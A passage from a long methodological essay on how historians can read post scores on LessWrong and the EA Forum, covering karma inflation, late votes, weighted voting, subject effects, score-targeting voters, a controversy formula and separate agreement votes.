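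This works well when scores cluster around the average, as people's heights do, but forum scores don't. A few very popular posts produce most of the standard deviation, so two great successes in the same month make each other look less exceptional. The number of posts also matters, because in a group of n posts, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 6.4 for 42 posts and 20 for 400. A post from 2014 could therefore never reach the highest values possible for a post from 2022, however popular it was.

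**Rank within the month** avoids both difficulties. Heavier votes don't affect it as long as they raise all scores alike, and one post with a very high score moves every other post down by only one place. Removing the meetup notices leaves Toner's post second. But rank doesn't show the size of the gaps between scores. The third post of the month has 154 points, barely half of Toner's, and would still be third with 286. Ranking also counts the best post of a quiet month as equal to the best post of a busy one. Second of 42 is in the top 5 percent, while second of 400 is in the top 1 percent, and it isn't obvious which comparison a historian should use.

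The EA Forum's inflation-adjusted sort dates from mid-2022. The proposal *Sort forum posts by* had pointed out that 32 of the Forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old, and the top three less than a month old. Someone involved in adding the new sort wrote that the proposal was why they added it then. Like FJehn's formula, the sort divides a post's score by the average for roughly the month of publication, so it gives the same result for Toner's post if it averages over the same posts.

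Users soon found that the sort still favoured recent posts. Most of the top results were about a year old or newer, and four of the first ten or so were from the previous three months. This would be expected if, as FJehn thought, the Forum was gaining both big successes and minor posts, because the minor posts would lower the average and make the successes look much larger relative to it. The user who reported the problem suggested dividing by the average of only the top posts in each month, or listing the best few from every period. The sort is still useful for finding old posts. *Improving Karma* found a correlation of 0.47 between the sort's ranking and that of the Decade Review, in which users had voted a few months earlier on the posts most valuable to them.

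### Corrections that need private data

*Sort forum posts by* proposed a different calculation, which uses the month of each vote instead of the month of the post. Every month has a fixed pool of credit, divided among posts in proportion to the points they receive that month. Suppose a post gets 50 of the 500 points cast in the month it appears, and 60 of the 6,000 points cast in a month eight years later. The later month adds more to the post's ordinary score, but under the proposal the early month is worth 10 percent of a pool and the later one only 1 percent.

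Using a post's share of each month's total adjusts for both growth in readership and heavier votes, because both increase that total. The measure was meant to find posts of enduring value, so it adds up the shares from every month, and a post that was extremely popular for a few weeks would rank below one that people kept returning to. A historian could use the first month's share alone as the best available measure of reception at the time, but outsiders can't calculate it without the dates of the votes.

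Such a correction would still have weaknesses. Olson, in *Is reddit experiencing "upvote inflation"?*, made a similar one for Reddit, where the number of upvotes per day grew from about 80,000 in early 2008 to more than 8 million in 2013. After he converted each post's upvotes to their December 2013 values, a July 2009 post called "test post please ignore" ranked first, with the equivalent of 1.56 million upvotes. Several others in the top ten were requests for votes, for example with a promise to donate money for each one. The corrected ranking favored posts that took the largest share of the day's votes, and in Reddit's early years those were often stunts.

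Old posts also did better than new ones on Olson's measure because of how Reddit displayed posts, which was unrelated to readers' enthusiasm. Until mid-2011, Reddit had one catch-all section whose top post usually came first on the front page. When the section closed, votes spread more evenly. The EA Forum made a comparable change in 2018, when it began ordering its front page partly by score, and adjusting for the number of votes will not remove the effect of that change.

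A more direct approach is to divide the score by the number of readers. *Sort forum posts by* calls the result a post's conversion rate but rejects it because people could manipulate reader counts. A member of LessWrong's team replied that they had tried something similar a few years earlier and found it hard to present well on the page.

Other users wanted to recalculate old votes at each voter's current weight, but they did not agree on whether this was practical. Raising the weight of one person's old votes gives more user karma to the people they voted for, some of whom then cross a threshold themselves, so their old votes must be recalculated too. One of the users raised a better objection, which was that a person's votes from 2014 deserve the extra weight only if that person already had good judgement then, rather than developing it while earning karma. Recalculation would also make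 the scores a less accurate record of the time, since it would give some readers of 2014 an influence that they gained only later.

### Votes that arrive years later

Olson left most posts from 2014 out of his analysis because people could still vote on them until Reddit archived them. LessWrong and the EA Forum have no such cut-off.

FJehn's list included a post AGB had written in 2015. AGB remembered it having around 10 points for most of the time since then. Its score rose gradually after the new voting system arrived, reaching 59 by April 2021. He was fairly sure that the post had not attracted much attention when he wrote it, but people had linked to it a good deal since, and he thought this had let it benefit from the new system's heavier votes.

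If his memory is roughly right, about five sixths of the score came from people who found the post years later. FJehn's method divided all 59 points by the average for a month in 2015 and ranked the post twelfth in the Forum's history. With only 10 points, its adjusted score would have been about a sixth as high, unless the scores of the month's other posts had grown in the same proportion. Another user, Emrik, later commented on FJehn's analysis that adjusting by the month of publication doesn't correct for votes cast in other months, and so favours older posts that attract new attention.

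The first-placed post had one too. A user commenting on the Forum's inflation-adjusted sort gave two readings for its top post, which was from 2014 and is almost certainly Toner's. In 2019 it had 70 points from 69 votes. By the time of the comment, it had 179 points from 125 votes. With the 2025 copy, that gives three readings:

| Date | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 | 69 |
| About 2022 | 179 | 125 |
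| May 2025 | 287 | not recorded |

Between the first two readings, 56 votes added 109 points, or nearly 2 points each. The post gained three quarters of its current score after the 2019 reading, when it was already about five years old.

New readers probably found Toner's post through later posts and guides. In June 2019 another user published a rebuttal, "Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question", which now has 164 points. A collection of good posts from 2012 to 2017 linked to Toner's in July 2020. Career guides, introductions to the movement and the results of the Forum's review of its first decade also linked to it. FJehn's 2021 article described it as the best-received post of all, which may have brought it a few more votes.

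Denise Melchin, another commenter, wrote that popular posts on the old EA Forum "simply fell by the wayside" as newer ones replaced them. The new forum let people sort the whole archive by score, and had a favourites section that encouraged them to read well-known posts they had missed. She concluded that, even after FJehn's correction, highly popular posts now look more popular than they really are compared with those of the past. Posts already near the top in 2018 could keep collecting votes from the sorted list in a way that those just below them could not.

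Outside attention also brings readers to old posts. The EA Forum's posts had 745,614 views in 2020, and staff published graphs of the older ones that were still drawing readers. "Are we living at the most influential time in history?" had a burst of visitors from the BBC. A post on whether to donate to the Wikimedia Foundation had a burst on 23 September, apparently from a link on the technology site Hacker News. The staff member who compiled the figures had never heard of one of the much-read posts, which was about income tax and donations in the UK. Most of these visitors probably had no account and didn't vote, so a post can keep drawing readers long after it is published with little effect on its score.

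Late votes are evidence of lasting regard. Toner's post, for example, clearly meant something to people who joined the movement long after 2014. But late votes can also make an idea look as if it was popular from the start. This error is worst for posts that became famous, which are the ones historians are most likely to look up.

### Recovering an earlier score

Jacobson doubted that anyone could work out a post's original reception without the dates of its votes. He is probably right about a typical old post, at least as far as the public record goes. A score of 59 on a post from 2015 could come from 50 early votes and a few late ones, or the reverse, and dividing the score by another number won't separate the early votes from the late ones.

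For some posts, though, dated records of the score exist in several places. Archived copies of a page show its score on the day it was copied. Independent sites such as GreaterWrong have list pages that show the scores of a month's or a year's posts together, so one archived copy is enough to compare a post with its contemporaries. Copies made soon after publication are the most valuable. A copy from 2025 is no better than today's page for learning what happened in 2014.

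Researchers' data sets are snapshots of the whole site. FJehn published the scores behind the 2021 analysis. JWS collected every EA Forum post on 7 July 2023 and again on 6 May 2024, and offered to try to share the data. Subtracting a post's score in an earlier set from its score in a later one gives the net change between the two dates. The later set lacks posts and accounts deleted in between.

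People also mention scores in passing. The score of 70 points from 69 votes is on record only because someone cited it to make a point about inflation. A figure copied from the screen is better evidence than one recalled from memory, and AGB acknowledged quoting from memory. Forecasting questions are more reliable because someone has to check the number on a stated day to settle them. But they are rare, and Barnett's established only the score of the year's top post.

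Where no reading survives, the number of votes allows a rough estimate for posts from before the change of weights. Suppose that all the votes are upvotes, that the early ones are worth 1 point and that the late ones are worth w points on average. If a post has S points from N votes, then

late votes = (S − N) / (w − 1)

For the 2014 post with 179 points from 125 votes, w = 2 gives 71 early votes and 54 late ones. The post actually had 69 votes in 2019. The close match partly reflects the choice of w, since this post's late votes turned out to average close to 2 points each. With w = 1.5 the formula gives only 17 early votes, and with w = 3 it gives 98. The formula can still distinguish a post whose score has hardly changed since 2018 from one that owes most of its score to later readers.

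A score recorded in the right month is better than any estimate, but it shows only the net result of the votes cast up to that day. Scores can also fall, as the short-timelines alarm post's did, and a hundred votes might have been cast in each direction between two readings 25 points apart.

The forums' administrators could publish each post's score from 30 days after it was published, without revealing who had voted, which would answer Jacobson's objection for recent years. This might not work for the old LessWrong. When the developers graphed the site's activity after the relaunch, they told readers to ignore a large spike in voting caused by a problem with importing data. The spike suggests that the database dates some old votes to the transfer rather than to when they were cast. If so, the timing of LessWrong's early votes survives only in any remaining copies of the original site's records.

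## Who votes, and which subjects draw votes

Even a score recorded in the right month comes only from the readers who voted, who are a small and changing part of the audience. Outsiders cannot identify these voters, but forum staff and users have published enough figures to give a rough picture of them.

### Readers and voters

In *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team grouped the site's active users by how long ago they had first posted, commented, voted or viewed a page while logged in. He reported that about 60 percent of voters had cast their first vote within the previous two years. The number of new voters had risen sharply since the site's relaunch in 2017, while the number of longer-standing voters had stayed level or fallen slightly. Commenters had been around somewhat longer, and about half had first commented more than two years earlier.

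LessWrong scores from 2012 and 2019 therefore probably reflect the opinions of largely different people. The turnover may be smaller than it looks, because many veterans opened new accounts at the relaunch and Bloom's method counted them as newcomers. He also warned that the number of voters in each group doesn't show how many points the group gave, which depends on how often its members voted and on their user karma.

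Bloom's figures cover only logged-in users. Logged-out visitors, who couldn't vote, viewed more than ten times as many pages.

In LessWrong's 2023 reader survey, which had 558 responses, about 23 percent of those who said how they used the site had never opened an account, and another 20 percent had an account but had never written anything. Among the 418 who reported their karma, the median was 20 and the mean was 935. A user with 20 karma has a strong vote worth 2. People who only read a site are less likely to fill in its survey, so the real share of non-voters is probably much higher.

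The 609 respondents to the EA Forum's August 2023 survey had also posted and commented much more than users in general. Sarah reported that correcting for this lowered the proportion who said they had voted. In *Take the 2025 EA Forum user survey* (2025), the team wrote that answers from the 2024 survey had been especially useful in planning the Forum's strategy.

The Forum's own records are a better guide to how often people visit. Of the 13,700 people who logged in during the year to September 2023, 5,700 were active on at least ten days and only 388 on two thirds of all days. A post that leaves the front page after a day or two depends heavily on those regulars for its votes, along with anyone else who happens to visit in that time.

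### Who has the heaviest votes

JWS's analysis of the EA Forum in 2023 found that a few people wrote much of its content. Activity varied so much between users that he had to plot it on a logarithmic scale. Votes are private, so his data cover writing, but users earn karma by writing, and karma gives their votes more weight.

He also found that the average score per post or comment settled between 10 and 20 for users who kept contributing. At 15 points each, a user needs about 67 contributions to reach 1,000 karma, when their normal vote doubles in weight, and about 667 to reach 10,000. The people who gained the most karma in 2023 were mostly those who wrote the most comments. In the discussion of *Revisiting the karma system* (2022), a user with the fifth-most comments on the Forum attributed their high rank to many comments with one or two ordinary upvotes each.

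The EA Forum's interim project lead wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025) that its few very active posters had an outsized influence on effective altruism. She often saw posts with fewer upvotes than she thought they deserved, and asked readers to vote more. Use of the Forum was still higher than in early 2022 but had fallen steadily since early 2023, so an idea posted in late 2024 probably had fewer potential voters than one posted at the start of 2023.

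Users occasionally look up how a post's votes divide, and one found that *Revisiting the karma system* had eight strong upvotes, seven normal upvotes, one strong downvote and one normal downvote. If the strong votes averaged 5 points and the normal ones 1.5, the eight strong upvotes accounted for 40 of the 50.5 upvote points. The post was about voting power, which may have made people more willing to use theirs. One commenter changed a normal upvote to a strong one after seeing the score drop.

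With these four counts, anyone can calculate the score as if every vote were worth one point. Here it is 15 − 2 = 13, with 88 percent of voters in favour. The total number of votes on the page is less informative. Until 2025, the EA Forum's total also included people who had only added a reaction. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, users who saw a comment with 3 votes and 1 point assumed that somebody had downvoted it, but it might have had one upvote and two reactions.

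### The argument over weighted votes

Defenders of weighted voting want the score to reflect the judgement of people with a record on the site. "I want the people who've proven themselves to have more say," a member of LessWrong's team wrote in reply to *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (Latin for "must be destroyed"). Its author, Czynski (2021), considered the system a catastrophe in progress. The team member conceded that weighting was a bet on the site's culture being healthy, but thought the bet was going well. He pointed to writers who had joined as newcomers and gone on to shape the site, including the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo.

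One of LessWrong's developers has also argued that weighting makes votes easier to interpret. On Reddit, the top posts in many sections have little to do with the section's subject and rank highly because they happened to reach the site's front page, where a crowd of passers-by voted on them. Weighted votes give regular users more influence, so a sudden rush of visitors changes scores less. This helps anyone comparing scores, although half a dozen regulars can still change the score of a little-read post.

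Czynski objected that weighting votes spreads what he called social proof, the tendency to believe something because respected people seem to. He argued that readers already defer to what well-known users write, and that weighted scores extend this deference to whatever those users vote for. He thought people would come to assume that well-known users were always right. He also thought that hiding scores from yourself doesn't help, because everyone else still sees them.

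Other users asked for evidence, such as a list of good posts by little-known authors with strangely low scores. Czynski had complained that the site's writing was getting steadily worse, and one critic replied that this could be true even if weighted voting was helping. But a user who believed they had been the first to propose weighted votes on LessWrong agreed that Czynski had found a big downside, though not necessarily one that outweighed the benefits.

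In a similar argument on the EA Forum in 2022, one user wanted even larger differences in vote weight, to learn what the best-informed users thought. Another replied that long activity on the Forum might show that a person knew what other posters thought, but was a poor guide to how much they knew about reality. This objection matters less to a historian of reception, who wants to know what readers thought, whether or not they were right. Weighted scores are still a problem for the historian, because they give extra influence to the readers most likely to have absorbed the forum's existing views.

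Howard (2025), in *Poll*, worried that people who write what the majority likes gain karma, which gives their votes more weight, and then use those votes to reward similar writing. A commenter, Knight Lee, gave a model with two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments score about twice as high. If vote weight were proportional to karma, each member of the larger faction would soon have a vote worth twice as much as a vote from the smaller one, and the ratio between the factions' scores would rise to about four, then eight, then sixteen.

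The forums' actual vote weights rise much more slowly than karma does. Suppose everyone in the larger faction has 10,000 points and everyone in the smaller has 2,500. Their normal votes are worth the same, so the ratio of scores stays at about two. If everyone votes strongly, the ratio is (67 × 9) / (33 × 7), or about 2.6. The feedback is therefore modest, at least when both groups are equally willing to use strong votes.

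In April 2025, Howard asked EA Forum users how much they agreed or disagreed with the statement "Vote power should scale with karma", and at least 67 people responded. Twelve of the comments show a position, ranging from 90 percent disagreement to 90 percent agreement, with nine on the agreeing side. Some supporters wanted smaller differences in vote power, and a user who disliked the present system suggested that vote power stop rising at 1,000 karma. Toby Tremlett, of the Forum's team, credited weighted votes with keeping moderation manageable and wrote that he usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero. Bob Jacobs, a critic, pointed out that polls about the karma system miss people who leave because of it.

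Jason, the user who gained the most karma on the Forum in 2023, gave an example of how the rules let a few strong votes outweigh a majority. If nine people each give a comment a normal upvote worth 2 points, and three people strongly downvote it with 9, 8 and 7 points, its score is 18 − 24 = −6, which is low enough for the page to collapse it. He suggested counting no more than a third of the votes on each side as strong when determining whether to hide something. Only one of the three downvotes would then count as strong, so they would total 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 and the comment would score 5.

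Several people have proposed showing or using unweighted vote counts. Czynski's mildest suggestion was to keep displaying the weighted number but sort posts and comments by the unweighted one. He also proposed showing everyone the unweighted number by default. An EA Forum user wanted to compare how posts rank under the two systems, but acknowledged that it would be hard to say which ranking was right. Publishing both numbers would help historians either way, since a large gap between them would show that established users had liked a post much more, or much less, than other voters did.

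### Subjects that anyone can judge

A post's subject limits how many people feel able to vote on it. Two EA Forum staff members described this effect after looking at the 2022 scores. Different groups of Forum readers are interested in global health, animal welfare, forecasting and so on, but nearly all readers have opinions about the effective altruism community. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people vote on usually gets a higher score.

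The staff members imagined an author who writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets some thanks and perhaps a few questions. The same author then quickly writes a post about the Forum's font, and everybody has an opinion. The font post earns far more karma, and the author may conclude that the community values it more.

All ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of the year's total karma. A historian who used the top ten to find out what effective altruists cared about that year would miss the subjects that received most of the karma.

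JWS's figures for 2023 show a similar pattern. AI safety had the most posts, but posts about the community and about building effective altruism each received more karma in total. The topics with the highest average scores included criticism of the movement's organisations and criticism of its culture. Climate change, decision theory and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) had some of the lowest. The low average for language models probably doesn't mean that effective altruists had lost interest in them, since GPT-4 came out that year.

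Some users replied that nothing needed correcting. They argued that the Forum exists for the community, so posts that interest most of its members should score well, and that the staff had no special standing to decide which subjects mattered more. One pointed out that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, ranked building effective altruism third on its list of the world's most pressing problems.

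One of the two staff members answered that the effect would appear whatever the community cared about. Even among posts about the Forum itself, a complaint about fonts would draw more responses than a proposal for better fact-checking, because the proposal takes more effort to assess. This explanation of the mechanism seems right to me, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in 2022 arose because some posts were easier to respond to and how much came from real interest. FTX collapsed that year, so readers had good reason to care about the community's affairs.

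Users may also read one kind of post and upvote another. One admitted to reading too many community posts because they took less energy, but gave nearly all their upvotes to technical posts. Another thought that high scores were usually deserved, but that many good posts scored low because they were too specialised or few people had seen them. If that is right, a high score is better evidence that readers approved of a post than a low score is that they didn't.

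The EA Forum has changed how prominently it displays community posts, which makes their scores harder to compare between years. In 2019 they had a separate tab. Later they appeared on the front page with a penalty, which was 25 points by default in 2022. In early 2023 the staff moved them into their own section.

### Technical AI posts and strategy essays

The same effect makes it misleading to compare a technical post about AI alignment with an essay about AI strategy. Anyone who follows the subject can have a view on whether AI companies should slow down. Far fewer people can check a proof about how an AI would reason about itself. In this invented example, each vote averages 1.5 points:

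| | Technical post | Strategy essay |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who feel able to judge it | 60 | 900 |
| Upvotes | 27 | 180 |
| Downvotes | 3 | 90 |
| Share of voters in favour | 90% | 67% |
| Score | 36 | 135 |

The essay scores nearly four times as high as the technical post, although a third of its voters disliked it. Even if all 60 qualified readers had upvoted the technical post, it would have reached only 90. Half of the people able to judge the technical post voted on it, so its score of 36 doesn't mean that the field ignored the result.

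LessWrong's highest-scoring posts fit this account. The top two of 2022, Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply, were both broad arguments about the danger from AI, and the top post of 2020 was about how to think about effort. Habryka, who can see the view counts, has described the most-viewed posts as those closest to clickbait or community drama.

The number of competent readers also depends on where a field's experts spend their time. One EA Forum user observed that most work on global development, animal welfare and pandemic preparedness happens outside effective altruism, so few of the people doing it vote on the Forum. The user thought this was less true of AI safety, where more researchers belong to the movement. A low score on a technical AI post is therefore somewhat better evidence that experts were indifferent than a low score on a post about development economics. It is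 still weak evidence without a rough idea of how many experts saw the post.

The most practical correction is to compare posts on the same subject. An EA Forum user proposed ranking each post separately among the posts that share each of its topic tags, then taking the median of those rankings. A post that scores higher than 40 percent of posts tagged "Community", 70 percent of those tagged "AI safety" and 95 percent of those tagged "Decision theory" would get a result of 70. The user had not tested the method and suggested leaving out tags with fewer than ten posts. The method also depends on posts being tagged properly, and on the EA Forum they often aren't.

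## What voters mean by a vote, and whether it shows agreement

Two posts on the same subject with the same readers can get votes for different reasons. LessWrong and the EA Forum have both asked users to vote on whether they want to see more of something, not simply on whether they agree with it. Most voters say they follow this guidance only partly, which would make a post's score a mix of approval of the post and agreement with its claims.

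### What the forums asked of voters

LessWrong users were arguing about what a vote meant within weeks of the site's opening. In *Positivist's guide to voting*, CannibalSmith advised users to upvote whatever they wanted to see at the top of the page. Yudkowsky added that they should vote a comment below −4, the threshold for hiding it, only if they didn't want others to see it without clicking. Another user argued that if everyone followed CannibalSmith's advice literally, nearly everything would end up hidden, because fewer than half of readers would want most comments at the top and the rest would vote them down.

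These rules concern visibility, not truth. But the user who started the discussion thought votes were meant to establish the nearest thing to a community consensus, which sounds much more like agreement.

An older version of LessWrong's FAQ asked users not to vote solely on how much they agreed with a conclusion, but said that voting to register agreement was probably acceptable in some cases, such as on a proposal that somebody wanted the site to adopt. One user complained that this left too much room to downvote opponents. Another replied that nobody could enforce any version of the rule. Under the simpler rule in the rebuilt site's FAQ, an upvote means "I want to see more of this" and a downvote means the opposite.

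The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, by Lizka, bans a few voting practices, such as voting with several accounts, and otherwise lets people use their own criteria. It also suggests that people not give an opinion a strong upvote because they agree with it and want others to see it first, or a strong downvote because they disagree with it.

The suggestions for normal votes are looser, allowing an upvote if "you just generally like it" and a downvote if there is a relevant error. Readers who reject an argument usually think it contains a relevant error, so they can follow the guidance and still downvote because they disagree. An EA Forum user similarly argued that people who disagree about a subject also disagree about which reasoning is bad, so downvoting bad reasoning will tend to mean downvoting the other side.

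In a June 2025 addition to *Will Aldred's Quick takes* (2022), Aldred, one of the EA Forum's moderators, wrote that the team was unsure how many voters knew about the suggestions. He said they were buried deep in a long page, and that someone who votes in a way that goes against them never finds out, whereas someone who writes a bad comment gets downvotes and replies. He asked users how familiar they had been with the guidelines before reading his note. Two said they hadn't been sure, but the guidelines matched what they would have guessed. One of them counted this as being familiar, and the other voted at the opposite end of the scale.

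### What voters say they do

The fullest early accounts come from *Essayquestion poll voting*, a twelve-question survey that a LessWrong user posted for others to answer in the comments. The answers differ so much that it is hard to describe a typical voter:

- One person had voted down more than a third of the comments he read and voted up about a tenth. He looked for unpopular views to upvote if somebody had expressed them well, and for overrated comments to downvote, especially ones that merely stated what people on the site already believed.
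- Another guessed that he voted on 1 to 5 percent of comments and 5 to 15 percent of posts.
- A third voted on three of every five posts, and downvoted only after a bad gut reaction that he couldn't talk himself out of.

One respondent explained why even a careful voter has difficulty separating agreement from quality. He would often read a post, think of an objection and go to the comments to write it. If somebody had already made the objection, he upvoted that comment because he thought the objection was worth making. He also agreed with it, since he didn't post arguments he thought were wrong.

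Other users admitted to voting on agreement and defended doing so. One early LessWrong user, told that votes weren't for this, replied that he encouraged subtler uses but would not accept shame or guilt for occasionally doing it. He expected people to vote on disagreement and then complain when others did it to them. In 2022, another user described her votes as roughly the product of how glad she was that somebody had written a comment and how much she agreed with it. She thought this was the best guide to what she would recommend to others. Under this rule, a comment she rates 8 out of 10 for being worth writing scores 7.2 if she agrees with 90 percent of it and 1.6 if she agrees with 20 percent.

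Several EA Forum users have said that they often upvote posts they disagree with. One of them reported downvoting posts only a couple of times a year, when they are offensive, very incorrect or very badly written, but doubted that this was typical. After seeing how people voted on posts about diversity, that user largely accepted the theory that people vote on such subjects to cheer or boo.

All of these people cared enough about voting to write about it. People who vote but never comment may well behave differently, and they were the group Aldred most wanted to hear from.

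### Voting towards a target score

Many voters also look at the current score before deciding. In the weeks after LessWrong introduced strong votes in 2018, a member of its team estimated from interviews with users that 30 to 60 percent of them thought of a comment as having a correct score and voted to move it toward that score. He called this a rough guess and didn't say how many people he had interviewed.

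The habit dates back to at least 2009, when a participant in CannibalSmith's discussion distinguished hard votes, which push a comment's score as far as possible in one direction, from soft votes, which only push it back towards neutral.

In *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, Harth asked LessWrong users whether they vote to move a post towards the score they think it should have. He asked after strongly downvoting a post that he would have given a normal upvote if its score had been lower. Respondents could answer that the target score was their main consideration, that it was one consideration, or that it hardly mattered. An EA Forum user who later looked at the results reported that most people took the current score into account sometimes but not always, which roughly matches the interview estimate.

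Some voters consider the current score before voting because, if everyone upvotes whatever they like, the most widely seen comments get the highest scores. A mildly pleasant joke in a busy thread then outscores a brilliant argument in a quiet one. A member of LessWrong's team described upvoting a joke at 5 points and taking the vote back when it reached 70. In the EA Forum question *How should EA Forum readers vote on comments posts tags*, a user pointed out that if two posts seem equally good but one has 20 points and the other 200, upvoting the first is more urgent. A commenter replied that this is uncooperative because each such voter cancels somebody else's vote.

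When some voters take an article's current score into account, the order of votes can make a large difference to its final score. *Karma votes blind to or accounting for score* includes a commenter's example in which ten people think an article is nice. Five upvote it whatever its score, while the other five don't want it to have more than 5 points. If the five who ignore the score vote first, the article reaches 5 and the others abstain. If they vote last, the others have already brought it to 5, and it ends at 10.

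The commenter's other example is an article by a crackpot that contains the germ of an interesting idea. Twenty people want to downvote it, twenty think that its score should be exactly zero and five like it:

| Order of voting | Steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikers, zero-voters, likers | −20, then back to 0, then +5 | 5 |
| Zero-voters, likers, dislikers | 0, then +5, then down by 20 | −15 |
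| Likers, zero-voters, dislikers | +5, then back to 0, then down by 20 | −20 |

In principle, people could return and adjust their votes until the order of voting no longer mattered. A commenter on Harth's question argued that the score would then be the median of everyone's targets, which he considered a good measure of opinion. This is not quite right if each person has only one point to give, because a score of 50 needs 50 more upvotes than downvotes. Suppose that 100 people each have a different target from 1 to 100. The median is about 50, but the score settles at 34, with 67 upvotes and 33 downvotes.

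Another reply was that if 45 percent of readers love a post and 55 percent find it unremarkable, a median score would not reflect the enthusiasm of the 45 percent. This problem matters more for new or unusual ideas. If voters ignored the current score, the post would end up with a high one, because most of the unimpressed majority would not vote. Harth answered that he didn't downvote posts just because he got nothing out of them, since other people might.

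Target scores also change the meaning of late votes. Suppose that ten people discover an old post and all of them like it. Six upvote anything they like, and four think it deserves 60 points. With one-point votes, the results depend on what they find:

- If the post has 20 points, all ten upvote it and it rises to 30.
- If it has 100, the six upvote it and the four downvote it, and it rises to 102.
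- If it has 100 and the four prefer to abstain, it rises to 106.

A historian comparing two snapshots might conclude that the post was becoming popular again in the first case and that new readers hardly cared for it in the second, although the readers and their opinions are the same in both. Today's readers are also used to today's scores, so a 2011 post with 20 points looks underrated to them, even though it may have done very well for its year. This gives target voters a reason to raise its score.

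The habit affects low scores too, because many people are reluctant to push anything below zero. One LessWrong user thought that voting an answer down to 0 meant "this isn't that helpful", while voting it below 0 meant that it was actively harmful. An EA Forum user felt that the difference between −7 and 1 was much larger than that between 1 and 9. A moderator there wrote that he might have downvoted a short note if its score had been above 60, but not at 1, where it was when he saw it. Some posts with scores around zero therefore had more critics than their scores indicate.

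### Split votes as a measure of dispute

A net score can't distinguish a disputed post from a little-read one, so a researcher might prefer to look at how evenly the votes divide. FJehn did this for the EA Forum with a formula from Reddit:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller number ÷ larger number)

If a post has no upvotes or no downvotes, the formula's special rule sets its controversy to 0. Otherwise the result rises with the number of votes and, much more steeply, with how evenly they split. Kit, a commenter, worked out the first four rows of this table, and the others follow from the same formula:

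| Upvotes | Downvotes | Controversy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.27 |
| 50 | 25 | 8.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

The first downvote adds almost as much to the score as the next nine together. Without the special rule, a post with 50 upvotes and no downvotes would have a controversy of 50^0 = 1, and the first downvote would barely change it. FJehn's monthly averages often fell below 1, so many posts had no downvotes, and Kit suspected that the graph mostly showed how many posts had attracted at least one. He also suspected that Reddit used the formula only to rank posts. The last two rows suggest that this is the safer use, since a post with ten votes split evenly scores as more controversial than one that 25 of 75 voters downvoted.

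FJehn reran the calculation without the posts that had no downvotes, and the trend stayed about the same. Controversy spiked several times in 2016 and 2018 and then declined. The special rule therefore doesn't explain the pattern, though nobody in the discussion could say what had happened in 2018.

It is less clear what divided the voters. FJehn had expected the most controversial posts to be on the usual partisan topics, but many criticised organisations, norms or individuals. A commenter, steve2152, said he generally downvoted a post only if he thought nobody should have written it, and often upvoted posts he disagreed with. If most people vote like this, the formula finds posts whose place on the Forum was disputed, and it may miss disputes about ideas altogether.

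Suppose half of a post's readers reject its main claim, but all of them are glad to have read it. If it gets 100 upvotes and no downvotes, its controversy score is 0. If a second post makes a claim that everybody accepts but is rude about a named person, and it gets 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes, its score is 100^(40/60), or about 21.5.

Target voting produces downvotes that don't show disapproval. Harth strongly downvoted a post he thought was good, and anyone counting the votes would have put him among its opponents.

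### Agreement votes

Users had wanted a separate way to express agreement from the beginning. In LessWrong's first thread for bug reports, one user proposed separate votes for quality and agreement. He argued that people were downvoting comments they disagreed with, which discouraged new ideas and drove away visitors who saw a page of highly rated comments for one point of view. He thought that even people who tried to vote on quality were too easily pleased by arguments for their own side. Another user objected that quality and agreement were too closely connected in people's minds to separate. A participant in CannibalSmith's discussion called the two-vote idea brilliant but said that the site lacked programmers to build it.

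When LessWrong's team introduced the second vote, for agreement, in June 2022, they hoped it would bring more appreciation for good comments that many users disagree with. The change also made it possible to test whether people had been using ordinary votes for agreement only because they had no other button. If so, the two scores should separate. One user wrote that he would be extremely surprised if ordinary scores didn't follow agreement in most cases, and he offered to bet on it.

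Other users doubted that the new agreement score would mean much. Reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, wanted the EA Forum to have the feature too, but reported mixed reviews from LessWrong. Some people found the page confusing, some resented having to make two judgements about every comment, and one planned to ignore the agreement vote.

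A more serious problem with using agreement votes as evidence is that a comment often contains several claims. In November 2022, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that climate change was far from neglected, and that effective altruists might try to interest Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, in other causes. The comment had 9 points from 11 votes, and an agreement score of 2 from 7 votes. A second user thought the comment was practically a truism and took its low agreement score as a sign that the Forum's voters no longer understood effective altruism. Somebody then explained that she had long been annoyed by the naive belief that unsolicited approaches to billionaires do any good. The second user conceded that the comment had been a poor example. One LessWrong user tried to avoid the problem by posting each claim from his comment as a separate reply, so that people could vote on each one.

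The total is also hard to interpret. One longtime LessWrong writer had a comment with a score of 8 and an agreement score of −9. He couldn't tell whether people thought it was good but wrong, or whether one group had upvoted it and another had disagreed. He had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true, and feared that this one would measure how much he resembled everybody else. Others said they already read "agree" as "true". But agreeing with a statement about the speaker can differ from thinking it true. If somebody writes "I see a parrot", a reader in another room can believe it without being able to say the same.

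Agreement votes have some of the weaknesses of ordinary votes. One user predicted that people would vote to move a comment's net agreement toward the number they thought it should have, as they do with its score. Another pointed out that agreement votes don't affect anyone's user karma, so a person who wants to reward allies still has to use the ordinary vote. During LessWrong's trial, one tester noticed he was casting many more agreement votes than ordinary ones, and another found herself more reluctant to agree than to upvote, so a comment's agreement total and its score may not come from the same people.

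### Why the two scores rise together

Near the end of 2022, an EA Forum user compared the karma and agreement scores on that year's comments and found that they were strongly related, as the would-be bettor on LessWrong had predicted. He had started after seeing a comment with strong agreement but strongly negative karma, and he looked for others like it. He recorded each comment's scores when he found it, in case his own post led people to vote on it.

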